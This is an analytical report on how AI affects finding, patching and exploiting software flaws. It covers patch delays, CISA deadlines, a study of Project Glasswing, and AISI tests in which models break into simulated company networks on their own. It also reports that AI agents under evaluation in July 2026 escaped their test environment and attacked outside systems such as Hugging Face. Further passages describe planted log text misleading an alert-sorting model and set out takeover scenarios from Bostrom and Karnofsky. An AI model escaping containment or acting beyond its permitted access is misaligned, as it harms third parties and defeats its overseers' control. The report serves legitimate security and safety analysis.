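Human programmers also write incomplete fixes. Li and Paxson (2017), cited by Lbath and colleagues, found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. Even the most accurate systems in DARPA's final had a higher error rate. Newer models are almost certainly better, but nobody has published a comparable error rate for them on real software.

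Cheap models can also write patches. On a benchmark of real vulnerabilities, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, compared with 81 to 84% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A small project can therefore draft a fix without access to a restricted model. But its few maintainers, who are already behind on reports, still have to review the draft.

### Installing the patch

The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly breach report covers November 2024 to October 2025. In that period, more than 13,000 organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median time to fully fix a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Blizine (2026) adds that organisations partly fixed another 58% and left 16% untouched.

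The 43-day median can only cover flaws that organisations finished fixing. If they fully fixed just 26%, more than half were still open, so a median for all the flaws could not be calculated. The usual wait is therefore longer than 43 days.

Some of Verizon's data came from the security company Qualys. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives a median of only 9 days from detecting a flaw to closing it, and says this did not change. Qualys counts each flaw on each machine separately, while Verizon's figure seems to cover all of an organisation's affected machines. For example, a company might patch 80 of its 100 machines within 9 days and the last one on day 43.

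Abbasi also finds that the share of these machine-level cases still open 28 days after CISA lists a flaw rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. The number of cases grew 78%, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million, although some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines. These figures imply that organisations closed about 343 million cases within 28 days in 2025, 59% more than the 216 million they closed in 2024.

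AI probably had little to do with this. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research. Verizon blames the number of flaws. The median organisation had to patch 16 from CISA's catalogue in 2025, up from 11. The far larger increase in CVE records came in 2026, so next year's figures may well be worse.

Organisations have several reasons to wait:

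- **Testing.** An update can break other software that relies on the old behaviour. In a 2021 study of automated updates to the outside code that programs use, projects accepted 65% of the security updates, and 3% broke the build. A company with hundreds of programs has good reason to test first.
- **Downtime.** Many patches require a restart. Hospitals and factories can't restart important machines at any hour, so they set aside maintenance periods. If a server restarts only once a month, a patch waits about 15 days on average even if testing and approval take no time.
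- **No available update.** PaperCut had no fix for the older versions that many of its customers ran. The same happens with old devices whose makers no longer support them. Their owners can isolate or replace them. Government guidance recommends isolation, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of how well it works.
- **Competing work.** A security team with hundreds of open flaws has to decide which to fix first, and somebody has to approve each change.

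Verizon suggests that its data may show a "speed of light" for patching, a limit on what any process that depends on human approvals and maintenance periods can achieve. Abbasi agrees and recommends automated repair, which Qualys sells. The data show that three years of extra tools and effort brought no lasting gain, but not that the limit is fixed. Some organisations consistently beat the average by patching likely targets before CISA lists them. In 2025 organisations closed 63.7 million cases this way, 12.1% of the total.

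Automatic updates avoid most of the approvals needed to install a fix. Nappa and colleagues (2015), cited by Lbath and colleagues, studied 8.4 million vulnerable computers. Patches reached half of them in 27 days for programs that updated silently, compared with 41 days for programs that waited for the user. Even 27 days is a long time when an attacker can write an exploit from a patch within hours. In large organisations, an update to ordinary desktop software may take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

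Automatic updates also leave testing to the vendor. A bad update sent to every machine at once can disable them all, so vendors often start with a small group and widen the release gradually, which leaves the last computers to receive the update exposed for longer.

### CISA's deadlines

The US government sets patching deadlines for its own agencies. A 2021 directive required them to fix every flaw in CISA's catalogue within a set time and report their progress. SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the directive didn't penalise agencies that were late. CISA replaced it with BOD 26-04 on 10 June 2026. CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack.

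The new deadline depends on four questions, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* lists:

1. Can outsiders reach the machine from the internet?
2. Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known attacks?
3. Can an attacker automate every step of the exploit?
4. Does the exploit give total control of the machine, or only partial control?

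An agency has three days to fix a flaw that meets all four criteria, according to CyberScoop. It must also check whether anyone has already broken in, because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside. Other flaws have deadlines of 14 or 60 days, and those with the lowest risk can wait for the next scheduled upgrade, according to VPN Central's *CISA Requires Federal Agencies to Patch Highest-Risk Vulnerabilities*. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) says that weekends and holidays count toward the deadlines, and that most well-run companies allow more time.

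Agencies had 180 days, until 7 December 2026, to start meeting these deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the government programme that approves cloud services, set the same date for its matching rules. No results yet show whether agencies can meet the deadlines.

Patching within three days would be soon enough for most n-days, since attackers took more than a week to exploit about 70% of those in Google's figures. Patching within 14 days is riskier, because attackers had exploited more than half of the vulnerabilities in ReliaQuest's 2023 sample by then. Even three days can be too long in a mass attack. The PaperCut attacker compromised more than 400 servers within about two days of CISA's listing. Patching within 24 hours of the listing, as CISA's guidance recommends for the most urgent patches, would have protected many of those servers.

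The directive also tells agencies which flaws they can safely fix later. That may help as much as the three-day limit, because a team that tries to fix everything at once will get to the dangerous ones late.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could search their own and open-source software for flaws. Mosk studied IBM, which joined in May, and the 12 launch partners, which include Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

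Mosk compared these 13 firms with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from all its models since September 2025, so none of them could join. For each firm, Mosk counted the vulnerabilities disclosed in each month from October 2025 to September 2026 and measured how much more the count grew at the firms with access. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the counts in both groups would have grown at the same rate without Mythos Preview. Growth did not differ significantly between the groups before the firms got access, and a test using a made-up launch date a year earlier found no effect.

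Disclosures at the 13 firms rose by about 120% relative to those at the Chinese firms. The average firm had been disclosing 29 vulnerabilities a month and then disclosed about 36 more. The increase covered every type of flaw and was largest for those that can do the most damage. The firms' own staff found about 32 flaws a month per firm, up from four.

The extra disclosures were probably newly found flaws, not old reports the firms had held back. Organisations usually reserve a CVE number when they confirm a flaw, so releasing old reports would have lengthened the median wait between reserving a number and publishing the record. That wait instead fell from 75 days to 22.

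The size of the effect depends heavily on which firms are used for comparison. Disclosures rose by only about 40% relative to 26 large firms outside China, and this estimate is less certain. Those firms are more similar to the 13, but some of them may have received the model in June, so the comparison ends in May and covers only the first two months of access, before the biggest increases. The Chinese firms allow a longer comparison, but most are much smaller, and they must follow different disclosure laws.

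#### Whether fixing kept up

Mosk thought a surge in newly found vulnerabilities might slow repairs, and tested this with reports from the Zero Day Initiative, which arrive whether or not a vendor is using AI. Firms with AI access fixed these no more slowly than before, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which package other developers' fixes for their own users, also kept up, taking a median of one day.

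This is encouraging, but it covers only flaws that vendors had fixed and disclosed. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 severe flaws in the first month, while the 13 firms together published only about 470 extra vulnerabilities a month. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 would take 21 months, although some partners were not among Mosk's 13 firms. A queue of unpublished flaws could be growing without affecting either of Mosk's measures.

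#### Why the share exploited fell

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure. After the launch, the share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall came from zero-days. The number of exploited vulnerabilities did not change significantly.

Both results can hold because the firms disclosed many more vulnerabilities that nobody was attacking. Before the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 380 vulnerabilities a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them (1.7%) within three months. If disclosures rise by 120% to 836 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops to 0.8%. That is a fall of 55%, and the estimates are too imprecise to distinguish it from a fall of two thirds.

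Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody has caught an attacker using it. A model that reads code finds flaws whether or not attackers are using them, so a large batch of its finds will contain few that are under attack and will almost inevitably dilute their share of the total.

Mosk thinks it is too early to tell whether removing those flaws will reduce the number of zero-days, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The 13 firms together also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in half a year.

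The study is more informative about the common worry that publishing more flaws helps attackers. The number of vulnerabilities with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures, but attacks didn't rise with it. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws. AI agents could increase that capacity, however. The comparison also includes only flaws disclosed by the end of May, before GLM 5.3 made a capable model available to everyone.

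#### How far the evidence goes

Mosk describes the fall in the share exploited as suggestive rather than established. The fall is statistically significant after one month but not three when compared with the Chinese firms, and after three months but not one when compared with the large non-Chinese firms. Attacks on Chinese products also take much longer to come to light, a median of 175 days after disclosure. Over the main period, only eight of the Chinese firms' vulnerabilities were known to have been exploited within three months, compared with 59 for the firms with access.

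The counts rule out a doubling of attacks on the 13 firms, but not a moderate rise or fall. Anthropic also chose firms with large security teams, which may be better than most at turning a list of flaws into patches. The study can't show whether attackers became faster, because after the launch they first exploited only five of these firms' flaws within 90 days of disclosure, too few to estimate the time to exploitation. Mosk also has no data on when users installed the patches.

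### Who gains at each stage

Defenders seem to have gained more than attackers from using AI to find flaws. A vendor has the source code, knows how the program should work and can fix whatever it finds. It may also get the strongest models first, but that lead is short. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models have taken about eight months to match the best closed ones on twelve security benchmarks. Small open-source projects benefit less because outsiders can now send them more valid reports than they can handle.

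The advantage shifts to attackers when a patch comes out. An attacker can have a model run an exploit and find out at once whether it works. A maintainer has to show that a patch removes the cause of the flaw and breaks nothing else, and no single test proves that. On one benchmark, an AI judge of security fixes agreed with a careful human reader 85% of the time, which is enough to help sort patches but not to release them without a person reading them. While the flaw is secret, this slower checking does little harm unless an attacker finds the flaw independently, and a faster patch leaves less time for that to happen.

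Attackers gain the most while defenders are installing a fix. They can attack as soon as they have a working exploit, whereas defenders may need permission to restart a server. AI could help by testing updates against an organisation's own software or identifying its most important machines, but no published measurement shows that it has shortened installation times.

Defenders can also make late patches matter less by preventing flaws or removing code that may contain them. Google has written more of Android in languages that prevent common memory errors, and the share of Android's vulnerabilities that involve such errors fell from 76% in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. AI can help with this. Anthropic used a model to remove a fifth of the code that outsiders can reach before logging in to OpenSSH, a program for controlling computers remotely.

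AI is less proven at spotting break-ins on unpatched machines. Microsoft reports that 80% of the alerts from its AI system were correct over 120 days of real use. In a separate test, AI systems that sorted alerts missed at least 40% of the real attacks in one scenario. In another scenario, an attacker misled a model by planting text in the logs it processed.

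## Whether more thinking shortens the time to an exploit

In laboratory tests, AI models now take hours to write exploits that would once have taken experts weeks, while organisations install patches no sooner than before. One explanation is that writing an exploit is almost entirely thinking. A chemist with an idea for a drug has to make the compound and wait years for trials, but an exploit author needs only a computer and a copy of the target program, and can usually find out within seconds whether an attempt worked. Using the finished exploit on ten thousand machines takes hardly more effort than using it on one, because copying it is free. If this is right, anyone who can think faster, or pay for more thinking, should have a working exploit sooner.

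### The argument and its critics

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), before any model could exploit a browser. He imagined a mind that works like a human one but thousands of times faster. The physical world would seem extremely slow to such a mind, so he expected it to prefer working with digital objects. He also listed hacking among six skills that could make an AI powerful, because an AI could use it to break out of confinement, steal money and take over other computers.

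Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares roughly estimate in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a machine could think about 10,000 times as fast as a person, even if it needed 1,000 transistor operations to do the work of one neuron firing. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while even a fast neuron fires only about a hundred times.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, bases his argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) more on the number of AI copies than on their speed. He estimates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. With 300 million copies, about 700 could work on each of the 418,000 vulnerabilities that have a CVE record.

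None of these works is about the time from disclosure to exploit, and the minds they describe are far more capable than current models. But if faster thinking shortens lead times in any field, it should shorten them for exploits.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that more intelligence quickly produces large effects in the world. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of applications and their adoption. They expect adoption to take decades because people and institutions change slowly, even when AI methods improve quickly. They also argue that automated tools for finding software flaws tend to help defenders more than attackers.

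Approval processes and maintenance schedules can delay a hospital from installing a patch for two months, but a criminal gang has neither. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up. Chismon starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive ones political, and reasons that AI is better at technical problems. Martin also reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

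Bruce Schneier, who publicised the OCaml maintainer's warning about AI and exploits, is more hopeful about defence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), he argued that defenders had more to gain from AI because attackers had already automated much of their work, while defenders still depended on people. Defenders can gain more even if AI also writes exploits much faster. The disagreement is mostly about what happens after someone has a working exploit.

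### A model in which only the thinking speeds up

Suppose an exploit takes *H* days of thinking and *W* days of other work, such as obtaining the right version of the target, setting up a test machine and waiting for tests to finish. If thinking becomes *s* times faster and nothing else changes, the total time is

*T* = *H*/*s* + *W*

If *H* is 22 days, the time RAND's exploit writers typically needed, and *W* is 3 days, the total at human speed is 25 days. The value for *W* is only illustrative, because nobody has measured it. Thinking ten times faster reduces the total to 5.2 days, and thinking a hundred times faster reduces it to 3.2. Instant thinking would still leave the 3 days of other work, so the speedup can't exceed 25/3, or about 8 times. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

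The ceiling depends heavily on the number that had to be made up:

| Other work | Total at human speed | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 days | 22.5 days | 2.7 days | 0.7 days | 45 times |
| 3 days | 25 days | 5.2 days | 3.2 days | 8.3 times |
| 10 days | 32 days | 12.2 days | 10.2 days | 3.2 times |

If the other work takes 3 days, the 10,000-fold speed-up that Yudkowsky and Soares describe would save only about five hours more than a hundredfold speed-up.

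In the laboratory, the work other than thinking seems to take very little time. Claude Mythos Preview's first Firefox exploit took just under an hour, including testing, although Xiao and colleagues had set up the target in advance. RAND's 22 days also included testing, so the thinking must have taken less than 22 days.

Outside the laboratory, most of the delay may be time spent waiting. In the PaperCut campaign, cutting thinking time to zero would have shortened the time from disclosure to break-in by only about 4%.

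The formula also assumes that the exploit writer will eventually succeed at any speed. But a weak model might never produce the exploit, however long it runs, and a stronger one might find a method that takes fewer steps. Better thinking can therefore save more time than the formula predicts.

### Stronger models on the same tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far models can get through simulated company networks without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) compares three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest network so far, which imitates that of a company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike AISI's earlier networks,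 Zero Energy had no weak route deliberately left for models to find, so they had to discover their own way through.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra was 2.8 times as fast as GPT-6 Astra on the same network, at less than half the cost. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. On the route that run took, the work that faster thinking could not shorten therefore took no longer than that. If GPT-6 Astra's runs involved a similar amount of such work, a better model could have saved about seven eighths of their typical 42.6 hours.

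GPT-6 Astra got through in every run that finished and GPT-5.6 Sol never did, so the two differ by more than speed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen before on its networks. Earlier models had mostly applied known techniques.

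The conditions were easier than those of a real attack in several ways. AISI tested the models without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls, but no staff were watching for intruders. A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login credentials, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

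The models also had no internet access, which made the test harder, and AISI thinks they can probably do more than the test showed. The five months spent building the network don't show how long human attackers would need to break into it, though some news coverage contrasted that figure with the model's five hours.

Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on other tasks in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The models had to find new flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate was 14% for Sol and 63% for Astra on easy challenges, 15% and 30% on medium ones, and 17% and 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, since Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones.

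The newer model was no better than the older one at evading detection, and both scored just over 50%. This may be because an attacker can immediately check whether an exploit works on a test machine, but can't easily check what a real company's defenders would notice.

AISI's earlier tests show a similar trend. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network with a planted attack route. AISI reports that it finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

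AISI also estimates a time horizon for cybersecurity, which is the length of task a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that this horizon has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown nearly sixfold a year. AISI's previous estimate was eight months, and newer models have since exceeded the revised trend. AISI warns that its tasks are few and too short to measure the latest models properly.

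A longer time horizon means models can do bigger jobs, but doesn't show how quickly they finish them. In one direct comparison, reported by Digital Today, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task (working out how a compiled program functions) that AISI thinks would take an expert about 12 hours. The model was about 70 times as fast, but this is only one task and the human time is an estimate.

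The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that attack skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. This supports the argument from thinking, because models are getting better at attacks without much training aimed at them. But Z.ai did train GLM 5.3 on security tasks, so general improvements don't account for all of the gains in attack skill.

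### Longer runs and larger budgets

An attacker can also get more thinking from the same model by letting it run longer. Until late 2025 this rarely helped, because models lost track of long tasks and could not recover from failures. AISI, working with Irregular, found that recent models can benefit from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger on hacking tasks. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks and expects that recent models would have improved further with more.

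How much extra thinking helps depends on whether a model can check its own work. The Decoder describes an AISI comparison in which success rates on several kinds of task kept rising with the computing budget, but every model stopped improving within the standard budget on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks. Extra computing helped most on tasks such as running code or testing an exploit, where the model gets feedback it can act on, and hardly at all where feedback was slow or missing. Medical tasks also differ from hacking in other ways, but this comparison is the most direct evidence that quick tests make extra thinking valuable.

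In the same comparison, which covered 78 cybersecurity and 211 programming tasks, the number of tokens a model needed rose steadily with the time a human expert would take. An attacker could therefore roughly estimate the cost of a difficult exploit before starting.

A longer run is more likely to succeed but takes more time. To get an exploit sooner, an attacker has to spend the extra money on faster computing or on several attempts at once. Suppose each attempt takes 10 hours and has an independent one-in-five chance of success. Making one attempt after another takes 50 hours on average to produce an exploit. Running 20 at once gives a 99% chance of success within 10 hours, at about four times the average cost, but even running 100 at once wouldn't shorten the 10 hours.

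Parallel attempts also fail together if the model can't solve the problem at all, as in Epoch AI's unsuccessful attacks on Chrome.

### Why the time to exploit fell before AI

Stronger models and larger budgets both make exploits easier to get in tests. The industry averages are much weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because most of the reported fall had happened by 2023, which Lbath and colleagues point out was before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software. Mandiant's mean time to exploit dropped by 70 days between 2018–19 and 2025, and it had already dropped by 58 days in 2023. The Zero Day Clock's median fell from 771 days for 2018 to 5.3 for 2023, so less than 1% of its fall came later.

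AI probably had little to do with the last 12 days of the fall in Mandiant's time-to-exploit figure either. Even in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 could rarely write a Firefox exploit, so attackers probably weren't getting many difficult exploits from public models in 2024 or 2025.

Several other causes could have lowered the averages:

- **Changes in the data.** Truncation, late record-keeping and a growing share of zero-days can all exaggerate the fall.
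- **Bought exploits.** A government that buys an exploit from a surveillance vendor can attack without writing anything.
- **Reused exploits.** Criminals can copy published code instead of writing their own.
- **Earlier starts.** Attackers can watch for new advisories and use commercial scanning services to find vulnerable machines.
- **Better detection.** If investigators notice the first attack sooner, its recorded date moves closer to the true one.

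Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed. None of them requires anyone to think faster, so a falling average doesn't by itself show that thinking time held attackers back. If anything, it suggests that much of the old delay was waiting, which attackers could shorten by being better organised.

AI could still be having an effect now, despite the early fall, because a median that has reached zero can hardly show further improvement. An attacker who cuts the delay from five days to five hours has reduced it by 96%, but that change would be too small to see on a chart that begins at 771 days.

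A second problem for the argument is that attackers use so few flaws. If the difficulty of writing exploits were the main thing stopping them, they should attack a larger share of vulnerabilities as exploits become easier to write. By the end of August 2026, Google had seen attacks on only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed that year. Mosk found no rise in the number of flaws exploited at the firms with early access to Mythos Preview, although those firms disclosed more than twice as many.

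However, attackers may not want more exploits if one already gives them more victims than they can handle, as in the PaperCut campaign. Faster exploit writing would then let attackers use the best flaws sooner, but they would use about the same number. The fourfold rise in attacks on the flaws that Google rates High Risk fits this explanation, but also several others. Most of these figures predate GLM 5.3.

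### Faster exploits, faster attacks and a lasting lead

Evidence that AI produces exploits faster doesn't necessarily support the claims that it makes successful attacks happen sooner or that whoever has the best AI will gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. People often conflate these three claims when they argue about AI and hacking.

#### Faster exploits

To write exploits faster with AI, an attacker needs a capable model, enough computing power, a copy of the target and a quick way to check whether an exploit works. All of these were available for Firefox and the Windows kernel, and models went from a patch to a working exploit in hours. Results on these same targets improved from one model to the next, which is good evidence that better thinking was responsible.

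The claim is weaker for targets that an attacker can't copy. Someone attacking a bank's private payment system may have no copy to practise on, so each test risks detection. The attacker then has to wait between attempts or buy access to similar equipment, and a faster model can't shorten these delays much.

#### Faster successful attacks

An exploit shortens the time to a successful attack only if the attacker starts promptly and finds a reachable machine that nobody has patched. It also has to work on that machine's settings, and the attacker has to get past other defences before someone intervenes. OpenAI's safety rules treat writing exploits and carrying out attacks as different abilities. As OpenAI defines it, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can do either of the following without human help:

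- develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

AISI considers its Zero Energy results evidence that the Astra models can carry out such attacks. The test didn't show whether the models could evade human defenders, and Irregular's results give little reason to think evasion has improved as quickly as exploit writing.

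An accident in July 2026 came closer to a real test. Lbath and colleagues describe how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating used an unknown flaw to escape their test environment. Without human direction, the agents then attacked several outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited previously unknown flaws in these systems. Hugging Face and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, independently confirmed this.

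The agents had no patch to study and were attacking remote systems, which helps explain why they took longer than models in the Firefox tests. But days to weeks is probably a better estimate than one hour for an AI attack on an unfamiliar organisation in mid-2026. Other models also reached real systems during evaluations that summer. According to Martin, most of them got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords, which needs no exploit.

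The PaperCut campaign is still the best evidence that AI can speed up a whole criminal attack, but there is no human baseline to compare it with. The public catalogues showed no general acceleration by mid-2026, and Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) nevertheless considers it highly likely that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient, and unlikely that it will change what they want.

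#### A lasting advantage over all rivals

Bostrom worried most about one project gaining a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough to dominate the world. Fast attacks would give a project that lead only if it also stayed ahead of rivals building similar models and defenders failed to close the holes it used. So far, rivals have caught up within months.

| Estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones | Lag |
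|---|---|
| AISI, cybersecurity tests through most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, GLM 5.3 | About 4 months |
| Lbath and colleagues, twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months |

AISI published its range of four to seven months in July 2026, but cautioned that it didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the recent jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The following month, GLM 5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at writing browser exploits, four months after Anthropic's partners had received that model. It is still unknown whether an open-weight model will match the Astra models as quickly.

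These lags come mostly from benchmarks, and documented use on real software takes longer to appear. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models needed about 10 months to find and confirm real flaws without help, and nearly 14 to do so with an expert's accuracy. They regard these delays as upper limits, since a model may have had the ability for months before anyone published a result. A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after releasing it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that such models are also much cheaper to run.

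The faster the leading models improve, the larger the difference in ability that a given lag represents. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a model that is four to eight months ahead can handle tasks about 1.8 to 3.3 times as long. If it doubled every two months and the lag stayed the same, the leader's tasks would be 4 to 16 times as long. Bostrom expected a decisive advantage mainly in a very rapid transition, where a project might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it before its nearest rival could follow. The records of 2026 show that hacking ability improved very fast, but that rivals kept up with much of the progress.

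Exploits are also poorly suited to stockpiling. Once EternalBlue leaked, criminals could copy it as easily as the NSA could. Defenders who search their own code with similar models may fix a flaw before the exploit's holder uses it, and each attack risks revealing the exploit to the vendor.

An attacker with a four-month lead could still do great harm. The PaperCut campaign lasted only about two days, and a better-prepared attacker with a stronger model could reach far more servers in a week. To make the lead permanent, the attacker would have to use those months to do something rivals could not later undo, such as crippling their ability to train their own models. No published test measures whether an AI could do that.
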